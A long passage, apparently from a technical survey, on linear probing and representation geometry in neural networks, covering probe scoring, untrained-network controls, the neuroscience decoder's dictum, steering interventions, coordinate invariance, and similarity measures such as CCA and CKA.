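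They scored the probes by R², the share of a quantity's variance that a linear prediction explains. For untrained networks this rose with the number of units and came close to 1 by about 100 units. From that width on, a linear probe could not tell the trained networks from the random ones. (The simulation is a generous one for random networks. Their input already consisted of 256 random cosines, so the two numbers were almost certainly linearly readable before the network did anything.)

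### Predicting the representation from the property

To separate the cases, Kutluozen and colleagues also reversed the usual linear probe, which predicts the property from the representation. They used the properties to linearly predict every coordinate of the representation, and reported the share of the representation's total variance that this explained.

The two scores can differ greatly. If two of 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, are the properties of interest, a probe that reads those two gets an R² of 1. The reverse score is 2/100, or 0.02, because the properties explain none of the variance in the other 98 coordinates.

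At 1,024 units, the forward R² was 1.00 for every kind of network in the simulation. The reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, 0.78 for those trained without it, and about 0.2 for untrained ones. In the networks with weight decay, the two largest principal components accounted for 99.6% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the untrained networks. Plotted against the two decoded numbers, the trained representation formed a flat sheet, while the untrained networks' representation formed a saddle.

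Weight decay matters because it penalizes large weights, which are needed to read from directions of small variance. A support vector machine with a penalty avoids those directions for the same reason. A network that can change its own representation can lower the penalty by moving a number into a direction of large variance. Kutluozen and colleagues proposed this explanation in advance, and the scores fit it.

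### Trained and untrained vision models

The experiments on real networks used simple drawn scenes with four people and two animals, in an underwater style and a western style. The twelve properties were the horizontal position and depth of each figure. The experiments covered several image models, with an untrained copy of each as a control. The main model was DINOv3-B/16, a transformer that Meta trained on photographs without labels. It represents each image as 768 numbers.

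With the same fixed penalty, linear probes had an average R² of 0.88 on the trained DINOv3 and 0.33 on the untrained copy. Part of that gap is an artefact of the penalty, which constrained the probes more on the untrained networks, whose features had 14 to 29 times less total variance. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty for each network, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. Training still made a clear difference, mostly for the small animals, so 768 random features are not enough to make these properties fully readable.

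But on the same scenes, an untrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, did slightly better than the trained one. A linear readout of the raw pixels, with each image shrunk to 32 by 32, reached 0.995, higher than any of the networks. A weighted sum of pixels was therefore enough to recover where things are in these drawings, so DINOv3's score alone doesn't show that the network had computed it.

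The reverse test separated the trained models from their controls more sharply on the drawn scenes, but on other images it sometimes ranked them the other way round. The table below gives the scores that Kutluozen and colleagues report. The dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D datasets contain images of single objects with known properties such as position, size or colour, and CelebA contains photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes.

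| Images and model | Forward R², trained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes, DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Drawn scenes, ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| dSprites, DINOv3-B/16 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes, DINOv3-B/16 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D, DINOv3-B/16 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
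| CelebA, DINOv3-B/16 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Untrained networks get high reverse scores because of the pictures themselves. When each picture shows one object on a plain background, a few properties account for much of the variation in the pixels, and therefore in the representation of an untrained network that stays close to its input. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse score of 0.84. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat the test as one-sided: a low score rules out a representation made up mainly of the chosen properties, but a high one doesn't show that a network has learned them. For two of the six combinations of transformer and single-object data set, whether the trained or untrained network scored higher depended on how they wrote the properties as numbers.

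Their reverse score also has a ceiling, because twelve properties can explain at most the variance of the twelve largest principal components. On the underwater scenes, the trained DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy reached 5%. Larger models did not come closer to the ideal. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3, the forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The low reverse score is hardly a defect, since a model that serves many purposes should represent more than twelve positions.

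Another test checked whether a probe trained on one drawing style worked on the other. For probes on averages of DINOv3's image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell when the style changed, from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained network's directions therefore had some meaning beyond one style. But this test doesn't always separate trained from untrained networks either. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the correlations across styles were 0.34 for the trained network and 0.31 for the untrained one.

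### The price of the reverse test

Invertible linear transforms can change the reverse score, but not the accuracy of the best linear readout. In the example with 100 coordinates, stretching the two useful ones tenfold raises the score from 0.02 to 200/298, or about 0.67. Shrinking them tenfold instead lowers it to about 0.0002. The best linear readout is perfect in all three cases.

Whitening shows the same thing in real data. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled all 768 principal components of DINOv3 to equal variance, its reverse score fell from 0.18 to 0.01, and the untrained copy's fell from 0.02 to 0.006. Nearly all of the difference between the two models had come from the relative variances of their components.

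So little was left because the reverse score equals the sum of the forward R² values divided by the number of dimensions when every direction has the same variance and the properties are uncorrelated. For twelve positions with an average R² of 0.88, that is 12 × 0.88/768, or about 0.014, which is close to the measured value. An invariant version of the reverse test would therefore give the forward result again, divided by a constant.

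So a high reverse score means that the chosen properties account for most of a representation's variance in the coordinates the network happens to use. Yao and colleagues offer a rule for when such a claim is about the model itself. If we can change the measured quantity by recoding an internal vector and adjusting the neighbouring weights so that the network still computes exactly the same function, then the quantity describes the choice of parameters rather than the function. The rule applies differently at different points in a network. Inside an attention head, for instance, a matching change to one of the two vectors that the head multiplies together can often cancel an invertible matrix applied to the other.

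The reverse test is still useful when the size of a direction matters, as it does for a learner with limited data, for later stages that add noise, and for further training by gradient descent. A measure for these cases should account for size. But a low reverse score is weak evidence about what a finished, noiseless network computes.

### Control tasks

Language researchers had noticed a version of the problem earlier, but they worried more about the probe than the representation. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can score well only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

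On the language model ELMo, linear probes and small neural networks were about equally accurate at the real task, but the neural networks were much less selective. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

Cover's count helps to explain why linear probes do well on this check, and when they wouldn't. If each word had a single vector of 1,024 numbers, a hyperplane could reproduce any division of 1,025 words into two groups. A large vocabulary has many times more words than that, so a linear probe can't memorise them all. It could if the layer were wide enough or the vocabulary small enough. Selectivity therefore depends on layer width and vocabulary size as well as on the kind of probe.

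Later work disputed the need for the check. Pimentel and colleagues, who argued for using the most accurate probe possible, saw no reason to restrict the probe if the aim is to estimate mutual information. Voita and Titov's description length makes a separate control less necessary, because a probe that memorises arbitrary tags needs a long code.

Neither reply deals with random features. An untrained network can give a probe high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control, because real parts of speech are fairly regular and random tags are not. Voita and Titov's probe was almost as accurate on the partly random ELMo as on the trained one. To learn what training contributed, a researcher has to compare the trained network with an untrained one and, given the pixel result above, with the input as well.

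### Exclusive-ors that nobody asked for

In early 2024, Sam Marks reported that a linear probe on a LLaMA-2 language model could often recover the exclusive-or of two apparently unrelated features of a text, such as whether a statement is true and whether an irrelevant word follows it. This was odd because the exclusive-or seemed to be of no use to the model.

Geometry alone makes linearly readable exclusive-ors hard to avoid, so finding them doesn't show that the model computes exclusive-ors of everything. Two on-off features define four groups of texts, each with an average vector. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane in three or more dimensions can separate four points in general position under all 16 labellings, including exclusive-or. Exclusive-or is impossible to separate only if the segment joining the two averages with one label meets the segment joining the other two, which requires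 all four averages to lie in one plane. Such an exact alignment would be surprising in a space with thousands of dimensions. The size of the departure from it still needs explaining, because it is large enough to stand out from the variation within each group.

Ordinary network units are one possible source. Write the features as a and b, each 1 or −1, so that the exclusive-or label is the product ab. A common kind of unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If such a unit receives a + b, its output is 2 when both features are 1 and 0 in the other three cases, which is the same as

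(1 + a + b + ab)/2.

The product appears with the same weight as a and b. A readout that also has access to a and b can subtract them and keep the product. A layer with thousands of units that mix many features will produce small amounts of many such products, whether or not anything later uses them.

The product also appears if one feature slightly changes how the network encodes the other. Suppose a contributes the vector a·u to the representation when b is 1, and a·v when b is −1. Its contribution is then

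a(u + v)/2 + ab(u − v)/2,

so exclusive-or becomes linearly readable if u − v has a part outside the directions that carry a and b on their own. Such differences are easy to come by. Rescaling each vector to a fixed length, for example, makes the contribution of a depend on everything else in the vector.

Some exclusive-ors may be useful to the model. Poulis and colleagues' truth probes, which ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, may have picked up one of these. A sentence without "not" is true when the city and country it names belong together, and a negated sentence is true when they don't. Whether they belong together is therefore the exclusive-or of truth and negation, up to a swap of labels, and it is surely a more basic fact for a model to record than whether the sentence is true. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell the two apart. If both are readable,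 finding one with a probe doesn't show which one the model computed first or which one it uses.

### From decodable to used

Neuroscientists face the same gap between what can be decoded and what the system uses. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe the principle usually used to bridge it, which they call the decoder's dictum. It holds that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They argue that the dictum is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, and decoding addresses only whether the state carries the information.

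Defenders of the dictum appeal to the similarity between a linear readout and a downstream neuron. Ritchie and colleagues reply that researchers rarely know which information their decoder used, so they can't assume that the brain uses the same information. They take the primary visual cortex (V1) as their example because its coding of orientation is well understood. Decoders reliably read orientation from scans of V1, but researchers still dispute why they succeed, as the debate over blurred images showed. Responses to the edges of the stimulus are another possible explanation. Although V1 certainly represents orientation, the brain may not use the patterns that the decoders rely on.

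Decoders of brain scans recover the direction of motion better from area V1 than from area MT, even though most neurons in MT respond to direction and fewer than half of those in V1 do. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order. Ritchie and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in accuracy comes from a response bias present in V1 but not in MT.

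The argument counts against the dictum's claim that decoding is strong evidence of representation, but decoding may still be weaker evidence. If a property were not linearly decodable anywhere in a system, that would count somewhat against the idea that the system represents it in an easily usable form. Ritchie and colleagues also accept the use of decoding for questions such as whether attention changes processing in V1, where the claim is that information is present, not that V1 represents it.

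Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Sensitivity, which decoding estimates, is the share of the uncertainty about a feature s that the neural response r removes, I(s; r)/H(s). Specificity is the share of the response's own variability that the feature explains, I(s; r)/H(r). Invariance means that other features don't affect the response, and functionality means that the brain uses the information. Their example is an area that seems to respond to the ripeness of apples. If every red apple in the experiment is ripe, the area may respond only to colour. If activity merely spills over into the area from elsewhere, it may be highly sensitive to ripeness but have no function.

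Specificity, like the reverse test, measures how well the property predicts the representation. When responses are discrete, such as spike counts, specificity doesn't change under any one-to-one recoding, because neither of its two terms changes. The reverse R² can change under such a recoding. Even perfect specificity doesn't establish whether the information is used.

### Changing the representation and watching the output

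A direct way to test whether a model uses a representation is to change the representation and observe the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation, which linear probes can establish, from using it. They propose that a model uses a linearly represented feature if altering the feature in the model's vector changes the output as a real change in the feature would.

Such experiments have supported some decoding results. In monkeys, Salzman and colleagues stimulated small groups of MT neurons with electrodes and shifted the animals' judgements towards the direction those neurons preferred. This supports the view that MT represents motion, regardless of its rank in the human brain scans. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues moved the hidden vector along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for one square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit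 the altered board.

Lee and colleagues describe a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing its activity steers the model towards writing about the bridge. They also cite a 2025 study by Agarwal and others of six behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, in which linear probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. This is some evidence that decodable directions and directions that steer the model tend to occur together, but a shared best layer doesn't show that they are the same directions.

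Interventions can also mislead, because the weights of a good probe are often the wrong direction in which to move a response. In the two-neuron example, moving a response along the best weights, (1, 4), changes the second neuron four times as much as the first and produces a pattern that neither cats nor dogs evoke. The system may therefore use the property even if the output doesn't change as expected. Moving the response along the difference of means is closer to how it changes when the class really changes.

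An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that replacing part of a hidden vector can switch on a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The output then changes as predicted, even though the model doesn't normally rely on that part of the vector. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers are allowed to recode the vector with any one-to-one map before intervening, they can make a network match any algorithm for its task.

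Yao and colleagues point to a subtler problem in work by Arditi and others on refusal, a model's tendency to decline certain requests. Arditi and others took the difference between two mean vectors and found that adding it to the model's vectors changed the model's behaviour, as did removing their component along it. The length of the difference matters only when it is added; removing the component depends on its direction alone. The study reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept the results but note that they support different claims, because adding a vector and projecting one out rely on different structure in the space.

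The link between the geometry of a representation and the success of interventions is mostly untested. Kutluozen and colleagues expect that directions from representations with low scores on their tests will steer a model well on familiar inputs but less reliably on new combinations or styles. Their own experiments read the representations but did not change them.

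## What survives a change of coordinates

Angles and lengths in a representation depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors, and those coordinates are partly arbitrary. A language model's output layer gives each token y in the vocabulary a score u_y·x, where x is the final vector and u_y is a vector of weights for that token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If we replace every x with Ax and every u_y with (A⁻¹)ᵀu_y, all the scores stay the same. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it can't favour one version over the other. (This holds for the prediction loss alone. Weight decay, which many developers add, does favour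 some coordinates, though rotations leave it unchanged.)

The original and transformed models compute the same function. If a measurement gives different results on them, it isn't measuring what the model computes, so researchers want measurements that are invariant to the transform.

### What identical outputs imply

Changing coordinates in this way preserves the outputs. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove a converse. Suppose two models produce the same token scores for every input in some set, so that Ux = U\*x\*, where U and U\* are their output matrices, with one row per token, and x and x\* are their final vectors. Suppose also that each output matrix has rank d, the number of coordinates, and that each model's final vectors span all d dimensions. Then exactly one invertible matrix A satisfies x\* = Ax for every input, and U\* = UA⁻¹.

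To prove this, we pick d linearly independent rows of U to form a square matrix U_d, and take the same rows of U\* to form U\*_d. Under the assumptions, both are invertible and U\*_d x\* = U_d x, so x\* = (U\*_d)⁻¹U_d x. The matrix on the right doesn't depend on the input, so it is the A we need.

If only the probabilities match, the vectors u_y are determined up to a shift shared by all tokens, because adding the same number to every score changes no probability. The rank assumption must then hold for the differences between these vectors. If the output layer also has constants, x\* can differ from Ax by a constant shift, which makes the relation affine. If the scores match only approximately, with squared differences that average at most ε², some linear map takes one model's vectors to the other's with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest factor by which the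 second model's output matrix stretches any direction. This bound is weak when σ is small, which happens when moving along some direction barely changes the second model's scores.

The theorem's assumptions imply that the table of scores has rank d, so two models that meet them must have final vectors with the same number of entries. This is more restrictive than Lee and Kondor's motivating example, in which the two models may differ arbitrarily in architecture.

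The theorem also covers only the last layer. Vectors in earlier layers reach the output through nonlinear steps, which can undo nonlinear recodings. Two networks could give identical outputs even if one holds (x₁, x₂) in a middle layer and the other holds (x₁, x₁·x₂). A linear probe for the product would fail on the first network and succeed on the second. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, or only approximate ones. For most probing studies, affine invariance is a reasonable minimum, but this theorem doesn't establish that it is enough.

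### Probes that stay in the family

Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should be closed under affine maps, meaning that if f(x) is in the family, so is f(Ax + t) for every invertible A and every t. Otherwise a property could look accessible in one model and inaccessible in another that behaves identically. They also want probes to be simple, which they define as belonging to a finite-dimensional family, one made up of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. They prove that the only such families of continuous functions, apart from the one containing only the zero function, are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear readouts with a constant, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

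A single coordinate is enough to show why a finite family of functions that survives shifting and stretching can include x² but not functions such as sin x. Shifting x² by t gives x² + 2tx + t², so a family that contains x² must also contain x and the constants, and these three are enough. Shifting a sine wave gives a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine, so adding the cosine is enough to handle shifts. But stretching it gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, and no finite list can cover these because none is a weighted sum of the others.

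The word "only" depends heavily on the definition of simple. Neural networks with one hidden layer of ten units are closed under affine maps too, since the first layer's weights can absorb the map. The theorem excludes them because the sum of two such networks generally needs 20 units, so they don't form a linear family. The same is true of the probe that Lee and Kondor favour in their own experiments, which multiplies two linear readouts and adds a third:

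f(x) = (v₁·x + b₁)(v₂·x + b₂) + v₃·x + b₃.

These probes are a stable part of the degree-2 family, but they are not a family in the theorem's sense because the sum of two products is not usually a single product. For vectors of 4,096 entries, each probe needs about 12,300 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for a general degree-2 probe.

A probe that may use only certain products of coordinates is not stable under a change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted two probes to artificial data with 64 coordinates and then applied 20 random affine transforms. They converted the full degree-2 probe by formula, and it reproduced its old scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. After every transform, a probe confined to the same 50 terms as before did far worse than predicting the average.

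Lee and Kondor's test on language models used subject–verb agreement. "Dogs bark" agrees because both words are plural, so the label depends on whether two on-off features match, as in the exclusive-or problem. They took vectors for subjects and verbs from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features, applied them to both words, and fitted another probe to the resulting 60 scores.

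| Model | Linear probe, AUROC | Product of two readouts, AUROC | Full degree 2, AUROC | Gain of the product over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 | 20.0 points |

The full degree-2 probe can represent every product probe, so its lower score must come from how it was fitted. It was almost perfect on the training data, which suggests it overfitted.

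The gain is real, but the task nearly guarantees it. Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence to stop the probes from recognising sentences. The result shows that grammatical number is readable at each word and that a probe needs a product to compare the two. It can't show that the model represents agreement, because the model never processed the two words together.

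Lee and Kondor also used invariance to move probes between models. Changing a vector along some directions leaves every probe's score the same, so they discarded those directions and matched only what remained. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B for properties such as toxicity and sentiment, then learned a linear map to Mistral-7B from texts run through both models, without using any labels from Mistral. The sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral, but the AUROC of the probe for attempts to get around a model's safeguards fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

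Some further probes transferred much better when the whole vectors were matched instead of only the visible part. In a separate test with eight probes, a ninth probe, for privacy violations, scored 0.929 on Mistral with whole-vector matching and 0.677 with the restricted method. Lee and Kondor count the lower score in the restricted method's favour, because users can take it as a warning that the original probes didn't cover the concept. That warning is useful to someone who has no labels to check against, but the probe works well with whole-vector matching.

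### Filters and patterns

As shown earlier, an invertible transform changes the readout weights w to (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the difference between the class means, δ, to Aδ. The two vectors therefore move differently, and the angle between them can change. In the two-neuron example:

| Transform | Weights w | Mean difference δ | w·δ | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | 5 | 31° |
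| Shear | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 5 | 45° |
| Second coordinate shrunk tenfold | (1, 40) | (1, 0.1) | 5 | 83° |
| Whitening | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 0° |

The accuracy is 86.8% in every row. A suitable transform can make the angle between a probe's weights and the mean difference anything from 0° to just under 90°, so a finding that the two roughly align depends partly on the choice of units.

Yao and colleagues prove that, with two or more coordinates, only a rule that always returns zero can turn weights into a displacement of the representation in a way that respects every invertible transform. For example, the weights (1, 0) read the first coordinate, so they stay the same if we add a multiple of the first coordinate to the second or stretch the second. A rule that uses only the weights must therefore return the same displacement after either transform. But the addition changes any displacement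 that involves the first coordinate, and the stretch changes any other nonzero displacement. Converting weights into a nonzero displacement therefore requires more information about the data.

Brain-imaging researchers ran into this problem when they coloured maps of the brain by decoder weight. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the recordings, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In its two-channel example, the class means differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second. Within each class the variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. LDA's weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no signal gets twice the weight of the other.

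The second channel receives a weight because it helps cancel noise. The noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding twice the second channel to the first reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the difference between the means at 3. Accuracy rises from 93.1% to 99.0%. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who might remove the wrong tissue by relying on such weights to decide where to cut.

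To recover the pattern, they write the recordings as x = as + noise, where s is the readout's score and the noise is uncorrelated with it. Only one vector a satisfies this:

a = Σₓw / var(s),

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the recordings, with both classes together. In the example Σₓw is (2.67, 0), which correctly puts the whole signal in the first channel. Under an invertible transform Σₓ becomes AΣₓAᵀ, so Σₓw becomes AΣₓw. The covariance supplies the missing fact, and the pattern moves in the same way as the mean difference.

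For LDA, the pattern is the difference between the class means, up to scale. For least squares, as Haufe and colleagues note, it is the covariance of each channel with the label. A researcher can compute both one channel at a time, without training a decoder. A decoder adds nothing to the pattern, but it is still useful for measuring how much information the channels carry jointly.

With other decoders, the pattern reflects everything in the score, which may include noise. If a decoder in the same example used only the first channel, with weights (1, 0), the formula would give about (1, −0.09). The second channel would appear in the pattern although it has no signal, because its noise is correlated with the first channel's. Haufe and colleagues note that a pattern is only as correct as the readout behind it. This matters for support vector machines (SVMs) and other penalised decoders, which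 may leave noise in the score that LDA would have cancelled. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the formula to SVM weights on the connections between brain regions. The resulting map is probably better than a map of the weights, but a nonzero entry does not prove that a connection carries the signal.

### Reading directions and steering directions

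A probe's weights have as many entries as the language model's vectors, so they can be added to a vector to steer the model. Bhalla and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, do this and also compare probe weights with steering vectors by the angle between them. Adding the new weights after a transform A has the same effect as adding (AᵀA)⁻¹w to the original vector, where w is the original weights. In the two-neuron example, adding the original weights moves the response by (1, 4). Dividing the second coordinate by ten changes the weights to (1, 40), and adding them moves the response by (1, 400) in the original units. Adding the mean difference has the same effect with or without this rescaling.

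Adding a probe's weight vector w to an activation x always raises the probe's score w·x, so a higher score after steering is not evidence that the model now behaves as if the probed property had changed.

Park and colleagues propose using the model's vocabulary to link two kinds of direction for a concept such as the change from male to female. The first is the difference between two output vectors, such as u_queen − u_king, which they assume is parallel for all similar pairs. This is a reading direction. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", a sum of the final vector's coordinates, weighted by this direction, gives the log-odds between the two words, up to a positive factor. The second is the difference between the final vectors for two contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding this difference to a final vector changes the probability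 of the female word relative to the male one, without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender.

Language and gender can vary independently, since English and French both have words for kings and queens. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable and require their reading directions to be perpendicular. Under the usual dot product w₁·w₂ they usually won't be, since a change of coordinates can alter the angle between them. Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product with an inner product w₁ᵀMw₂. They prove that if M makes the reading directions of every separable pair perpendicular, then Mw is the steering direction for the concept that w reads.

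One way to find M without listing thousands of concepts is to assume that learning one concept from a randomly chosen word reveals little about a separable one. For example, knowing that a word is French hardly changes the chance that it refers to a woman. One matrix consistent with this assumption is M = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary, with every token counted once. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still builds on this change of coordinates.

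Σₓw and C⁻¹w can differ, but both transform correctly under every invertible transform, so invariance is no basis for choosing between them. If French texts in the data are mostly about men, the concepts French and male vary together, and Σₓw for French will include some of the male direction. C⁻¹w won't if the vocabulary is balanced. The choice depends on whether one wants to know how a model's vectors usually change with a concept or how to change that concept alone.

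The proof that M converts reading directions into steering directions requires each concept to have enough separable concepts to fill the remaining dimensions. In a large model that means thousands, and it is hard to know whether so many exist. The more damaging criticism is that the orthogonality may mean very little. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha and others, 2025) reports that it appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

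There are two mundane reasons to expect right angles between separable concepts. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, so unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. Multiplying by C⁻¹ also whitens the output vectors, which shrinks any large component that many of them share and pushes the remaining angles towards 90°. Right angles between separable concepts would be informative only if non-separable concepts, such as a change from English to French and one from English to Russian, were clearly not at right angles. The inner product could still be useful for steering, which one can test directly.

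A more recent approach doesn't rely on fixed angles. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding probe weights to a vector a "basic type mismatch". Instead of the vector, they add the weights to the average output vector that the model predicts:

φ(x) = Σ p(y | x) u_y.

The new method then finds the vector x whose predictions give the new average. Among all vectors that reach a chosen probe score, it picks the one whose predictions differ least from the original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ordinary steering picks the closest one in straight-line distance, which depends on the coordinates. Since φ and the weights transform by the same rule, the new method has the same effect in all coordinates.

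Ordinary steering and the new method were each used on Gemma-3-4B to change the next verb from a form like "maintain" to one like "maintains" after a sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while the new method moved it directly from one verb form to the other. The new method applies only to vectors that feed straight into a softmax, and it needs a good probe to start from.

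### What similarity measures compare

Researchers who compare whole networks face the same choice of coordinates. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same result after any invertible linear transform of either representation. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is invariant to fewer transforms. For each representation, it subtracts the mean vector and tabulates the dot products between the vectors for every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine between the two tables, treated as lists of numbers. Rotations don't change dot products, and uniform scaling cancels in the cosine, but other invertible linear transforms can change the score.

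For example, when 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance are compared with a copy in which one coordinate is ten times larger, CCA gives a perfect score of 1. CKA gives about 0.20, because the enlarged coordinate dominates one of the tables. Kornblith and colleagues describe linear CKA as resembling CCA with each direction weighted by its share of the variance.

Harvey and colleagues showed that both measures also have a meaning in terms of decoding. Suppose we want to read out a target z, a list with one number for each of M inputs, from a representation X, whose rows are the vectors for those inputs with the mean subtracted. The weights maximise the match between z and the readout's outputs, minus a cost ½wᵀGw:

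w = (1/M) G⁻¹Xᵀz.

The outputs for a target vector z are Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/M) XG⁻¹Xᵀ. A second representation Y gives outputs K_Y z, and the inner product of the two output vectors is zᵀK_X K_Y z. If the entries of z are random and uncorrelated with unit variance, the average of this inner product over all targets is the trace of K_X K_Y, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in K_X and K_Y.

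The resulting measure depends on the penalty. If G is the covariance of the representation, the penalty applies to the readout's activity, which an invertible transform doesn't affect, and the normalised average is the mean squared canonical correlation from CCA. If G is a multiple of the identity, the penalty applies to the size of the weights, as in the SVM, and the result is linear CKA. Invertible transforms can change the size of the weights a readout needs, so linear CKA, unlike CCA, is not invariant to all of them. Combining the two penalties gives ridge regression and a measure called GULP.

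CKA's readouts are "optimal" only in a limited sense. With G a multiple of the identity, the readout weights are proportional to Xᵀz. If z has equal numbers of 1s and −1s, the weights are proportional to the difference between the class means. CKA then compares nearest-mean readouts, which ignore correlations in the noise and favor the directions in which the data vary most.

The random targets are another limitation. Their values for two photographs of cats are no more alike than their values for a cat and a car, while the tasks that brains and networks perform are much more regular. Two networks could have a high average agreement and still disagree on the property a researcher cares about. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing readouts for chosen targets instead, and derive formulas for the targets on which two representations agree most and least.

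Decoding is also related to the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains between two clouds of points after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. If this distance is small, the readouts must agree closely on average. Close average agreement implies a small distance only when the difference between the two tables K_X and K_Y is concentrated in a few dimensions.

Both measures become unreliable with few inputs. CCA generally can't tell networks apart once they have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. CKA rises, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this can produce spurious similarity. It rises because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, whatever the networks compute.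 For two independent sets of 400 random vectors (one per input), each with 4,096 entries, linear CKA is about 0.91.

Even a reliable score for agreement between readouts does not show how each system produces its outputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues for comparing the internal organisation of neural populations as well. It cites experiments by Avitan and Golan in which the researchers knew which model had generated the data, but a different model frequently had the best linear readout.

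### Stating which transforms count

Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by the largest set of transforms that leaves them unchanged. Some of their results, with the best linear accuracy added, are:

| Unchanged by | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Every invertible affine transform | Best linear accuracy, number of dimensions that the vectors span, CCA |
| Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts | Angles between directions, leading principal components, nearest neighbours, linear CKA |
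| Rotation and shifts only | Lengths, distances, size of a steering vector, Procrustes distance |

One proposal is that every study of representations should state which transforms it treats as only a change of description. The study should also state what kind of object it examines (such as a displacement or a set of weights), how that object is produced, what claim it makes, and where in the network it takes the vectors. The set of transforms must include every transform that the architecture can absorb without changing its outputs. A study can choose a larger set, which makes its claim stronger.

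Attention heads show why the exact point matters. A head multiplies a query vector q from one token by a key vector k from another, and only the product q·k affects which tokens it attends to. Multiplying all queries by A and all keys by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every product unchanged, but it changes the angles between keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses those angles to decide which stored keys to discard. Two models that compute exactly the same function could therefore discard different tokens. (Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. This permits fewer transforms, but still enough to change the angles.)

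Yao and colleagues suggest a replacement that measures how far two keys differ in their effect on attention:

d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries.

The mean squared change in q·k when one key replaces another is the same in all coordinates that give the same products. The objection is to using angles between keys to explain the computation, not to the claim that KeyDiff works.

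A trained model has one particular set of weights and therefore one particular geometry, so one could object that changes of coordinates are irrelevant to it. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry is a fact about that model. But they argue that if the geometry varies among sets of weights that compute the same function, it is a property of that model's weights and the training that produced them, and that anyone who claims more should show that it recurs across training runs.

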